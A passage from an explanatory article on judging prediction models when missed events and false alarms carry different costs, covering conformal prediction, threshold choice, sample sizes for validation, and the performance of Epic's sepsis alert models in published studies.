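The same precaution applies to any guarantee that holds on average. *Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one in, say, 90% of cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested it on 15 datasets with rare classes. The standard method met its overall target, but its sets sometimes contained the true label for 1% or fewer of the rare cases.

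In the three-group model with a 90% target, for example, the standard method keeps a label only if its predicted probability is at least 96%. The lower two groups get the single label "no event", and the top group gets no label. The resulting sets contain the true label in 98.5% of all cases, but in none of the cases where the event occurs.

Setting a separate cutoff for each class restores the guarantee. In the 15 datasets it raised coverage of the rare class by 62 percentage points on average. But it can leave many undecided cases, which Singh and his co-authors pass to a human reviewer. In the three-group example, all 90,000 cases in the lowest group would get both labels. If the reviewers made no mistakes, reviewing these cases would prevent 180 misses, which at *r* = 50 cost as much as 9,000 false alarms. The reviews would therefore be worthwhile only if each cost less than a tenth as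 much as a false alarm, which is not the case where the main cost of a false alarm is the time someone spends reviewing it.

### Train with and without the costs

The unweighted model needs the right threshold before it is compared with a weighted one. Autor and colleagues did this with their X-rays, and adjusting the threshold after training gave a lower weighted loss than training with weights. The following table shows the weighted loss each combination would give in the three-group example, for a model that can represent all three groups and one that can represent only two.

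| Weight on events | Threshold | Flexible model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 1/51 | 18,180 | 27,540 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 18,180 | 18,180 |
| 50 | 1/51 | 99,000 | 99,000 |

A developer who compared only the two rows with a threshold of 0.5 would conclude that weighting cut the cost by almost two thirds. For the flexible model, all of that saving comes from the threshold. For the two-group model, 22,460 of the 31,820 saved comes from the threshold and the other 9,360 from learning a more useful distinction. Only the middle two rows give evidence about whether the costs belong in training.

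In *Hypothesis*, Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues propose training on the goal itself, with net benefit as the objective, because minimising the usual loss may sometimes fail to maximise net benefit. The two-group model is an example of this failure. A model trained on net benefit is checked the same way, by measuring its net benefit on new cases.

### How many events the check needs

These comparisons are usually limited by the number of events rather than the number of cases. At a base rate of 1%, a test set of 2,000 cases contains only about 20 events. The table shows how precisely 20 and 1,000 events allow us to estimate the share of events that the three-group model misses, which is actually 18%. The last column adds the cost of the model's 9,180 false alarms, treated as known.

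| Events in the test | Missed | 95% confidence interval for the share missed | Cost per 100,000 cases at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5.7–43.7% | 12,000–31,000 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 15.7–20.5% | 17,000–19,400 |
| 20 | 0 | up to 13.9% | up to 16,100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | up to 0.3% | up to 9,300 |

(The limits in the last two rows are one-sided.)

With 20 events, the range of possible costs includes 27,540, the cost of the worse policy. A model that misses one event in seven on average could still catch all 20. A test with no events provides no information about the miss rate, however many cases the model gets right.

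Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many studies that test a medical model on new patients are too small to give reliable answers. A common rule of thumb asks for 100 events and 100 non-events, but simulations suggest that precise results often require more than 200 of each. They recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting. For a model of mechanical heart valve failure, with a base rate of 1.8%, estimating calibration and discrimination precisely would require 9,835 patients, including 177 with the event. Estimating net benefit at a threshold of 8% would require 6,443 patients, including 116 with the event. For the three-group model, measuring the share of events missed to within five percentage points requires about 230 events, or 23,000 cases.

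Choosing between two models can take fewer events than measuring either one precisely, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. The full model and the one with merged lower groups disagree on 9,000 of the 100,000 cases. A test with about 80 events would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference in cost. With only 20 events, the difference would seldom be significant, but the better model would still have the lower measured cost about 93% of the time.

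Researchers disagree about whether statistical significance should matter here. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should take the option with the highest expected benefit, significant or not, and use confidence intervals mainly to decide whether to collect more data. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, also doubt that a narrow interval is the right target for net benefit. Their view seems correct when somebody has to choose a model today and either choice is easy to reverse. It seems less convincing when the alternative is to wait, or when a hospital is about to replace a system that already works tolerably.

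### A sepsis alarm in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (6.6%) involved sepsis. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

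The full counts were 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 of them correct. Precision was therefore 12%, with about seven false alarms for each hit. No cost ratio accompanied the alerts, but the counts show which ratios would justify them. The model is cheaper than never raising an alarm when

1,709*r* + 6,128 < 2,552*r*, that is, when *r* > 7.3.

It is cheaper than checking every patient, which would cause 35,903 false alarms, when *r* < 17.4. So at this threshold the alerts made sense only for a hospital that considered a missed case between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio above 17 seems easy to defend if a false alarm costs a nurse a few minutes, though less so if it leads to needless antibiotics. (A lower threshold might have served such a hospital better than either policy.)

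Even that range makes the model look more useful than it was, because doctors were already looking for sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly. If the other 6,788 alerts changed nothing, the model was worth using only if finding one such patient justified 37 useless alerts.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the alerts in this test went off at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could only add to the 67% of cases missed. With an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, the model could not separate sepsis cases from other patients well at any threshold.

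Later tests of the same version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 hospital visits, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who already suspected an infection. When researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

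### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with 7,401 cases of sepsis. For each health system, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases. The last column below, calculated from their rounded figures, gives the cost ratios for which the alerts would then be better than either never raising an alarm or always raising one.

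| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold score | Precision | Worth using when *r* is roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 7–50 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 3–30 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 3–65 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 4–130 |

The second version was better than the first on every measure at every site. At the same catch rate, the first version had a precision of only 7–14% in these health systems. The second version's AUCs fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could be adopting a very different cost ratio.

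The figures also depend on what counts as one alarm. The table counts each visit once, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately, they found that staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same gap in 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using a version that Epic had not tuned to local patients. When they counted predictions instead of stays, false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each true one, and AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting stays makes the model look better partly because most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm, and partly because alerts that come long before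 a case of sepsis are not counted.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alerts early on, and muting then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time. Some of the drop depends on how false alerts are defined, since an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false here but a nurse might find it useful. But a hospital that wants timely alerts should test the model with muting on.

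### Wrong labels and missing costs

These checks all assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose somebody wrongly recorded 2% of the non-events in the three-group example as events. The lowest group would then appear to have an event rate of 2.2%, just above the threshold of 1/51, and the calculation would result in an alarm for every case. The real cost would be 99,000, but the cost calculated from the recorded outcomes would appear to be the lowest possible. A larger sample with the same errors would make the wrong answer more precise without correcting it.

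The sepsis model had this problem from the beginning. Epic's original definition of sepsis relied on billing codes. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes researchers who considered this imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Much of the dispute about the model's accuracy was about which patients had sepsis.

The newer definition, which Wong and colleagues used, also misses cases because it counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated are recorded as non-events. If the model overlooks them too, the result counts as a correct negative. An alarm would be most valuable for these patients, but it would be counted as false.

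An alarm can also change the outcome used to judge it. It can look false because it prevented the event, as with the repaired machine, or look correct because of how people responded to it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They note that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the new version, but the old version had also been raising alerts. The Boston test is more reassuring because the model ran silently there and its precision per stay was still 14.5%, close to the lower end of the range in the four health systems.

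Excluding cases can also distort the count. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them all as misses would lower the share of cases caught from 60% to 42%, although doctors had evidently begun to treat these patients without an alert.

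A table of hits and misses for sepsis leaves out some harms, so calculations based on it leave them out too. For example, needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread to people who were never in the dataset, and a nurse who answers 30 false alerts has less time for patients with other illnesses. Finding such harms requires observing what happens when people use the system, ideally by comparing hospital wards with and without it. The 2026 studies didn't measure whether fewer patients died.
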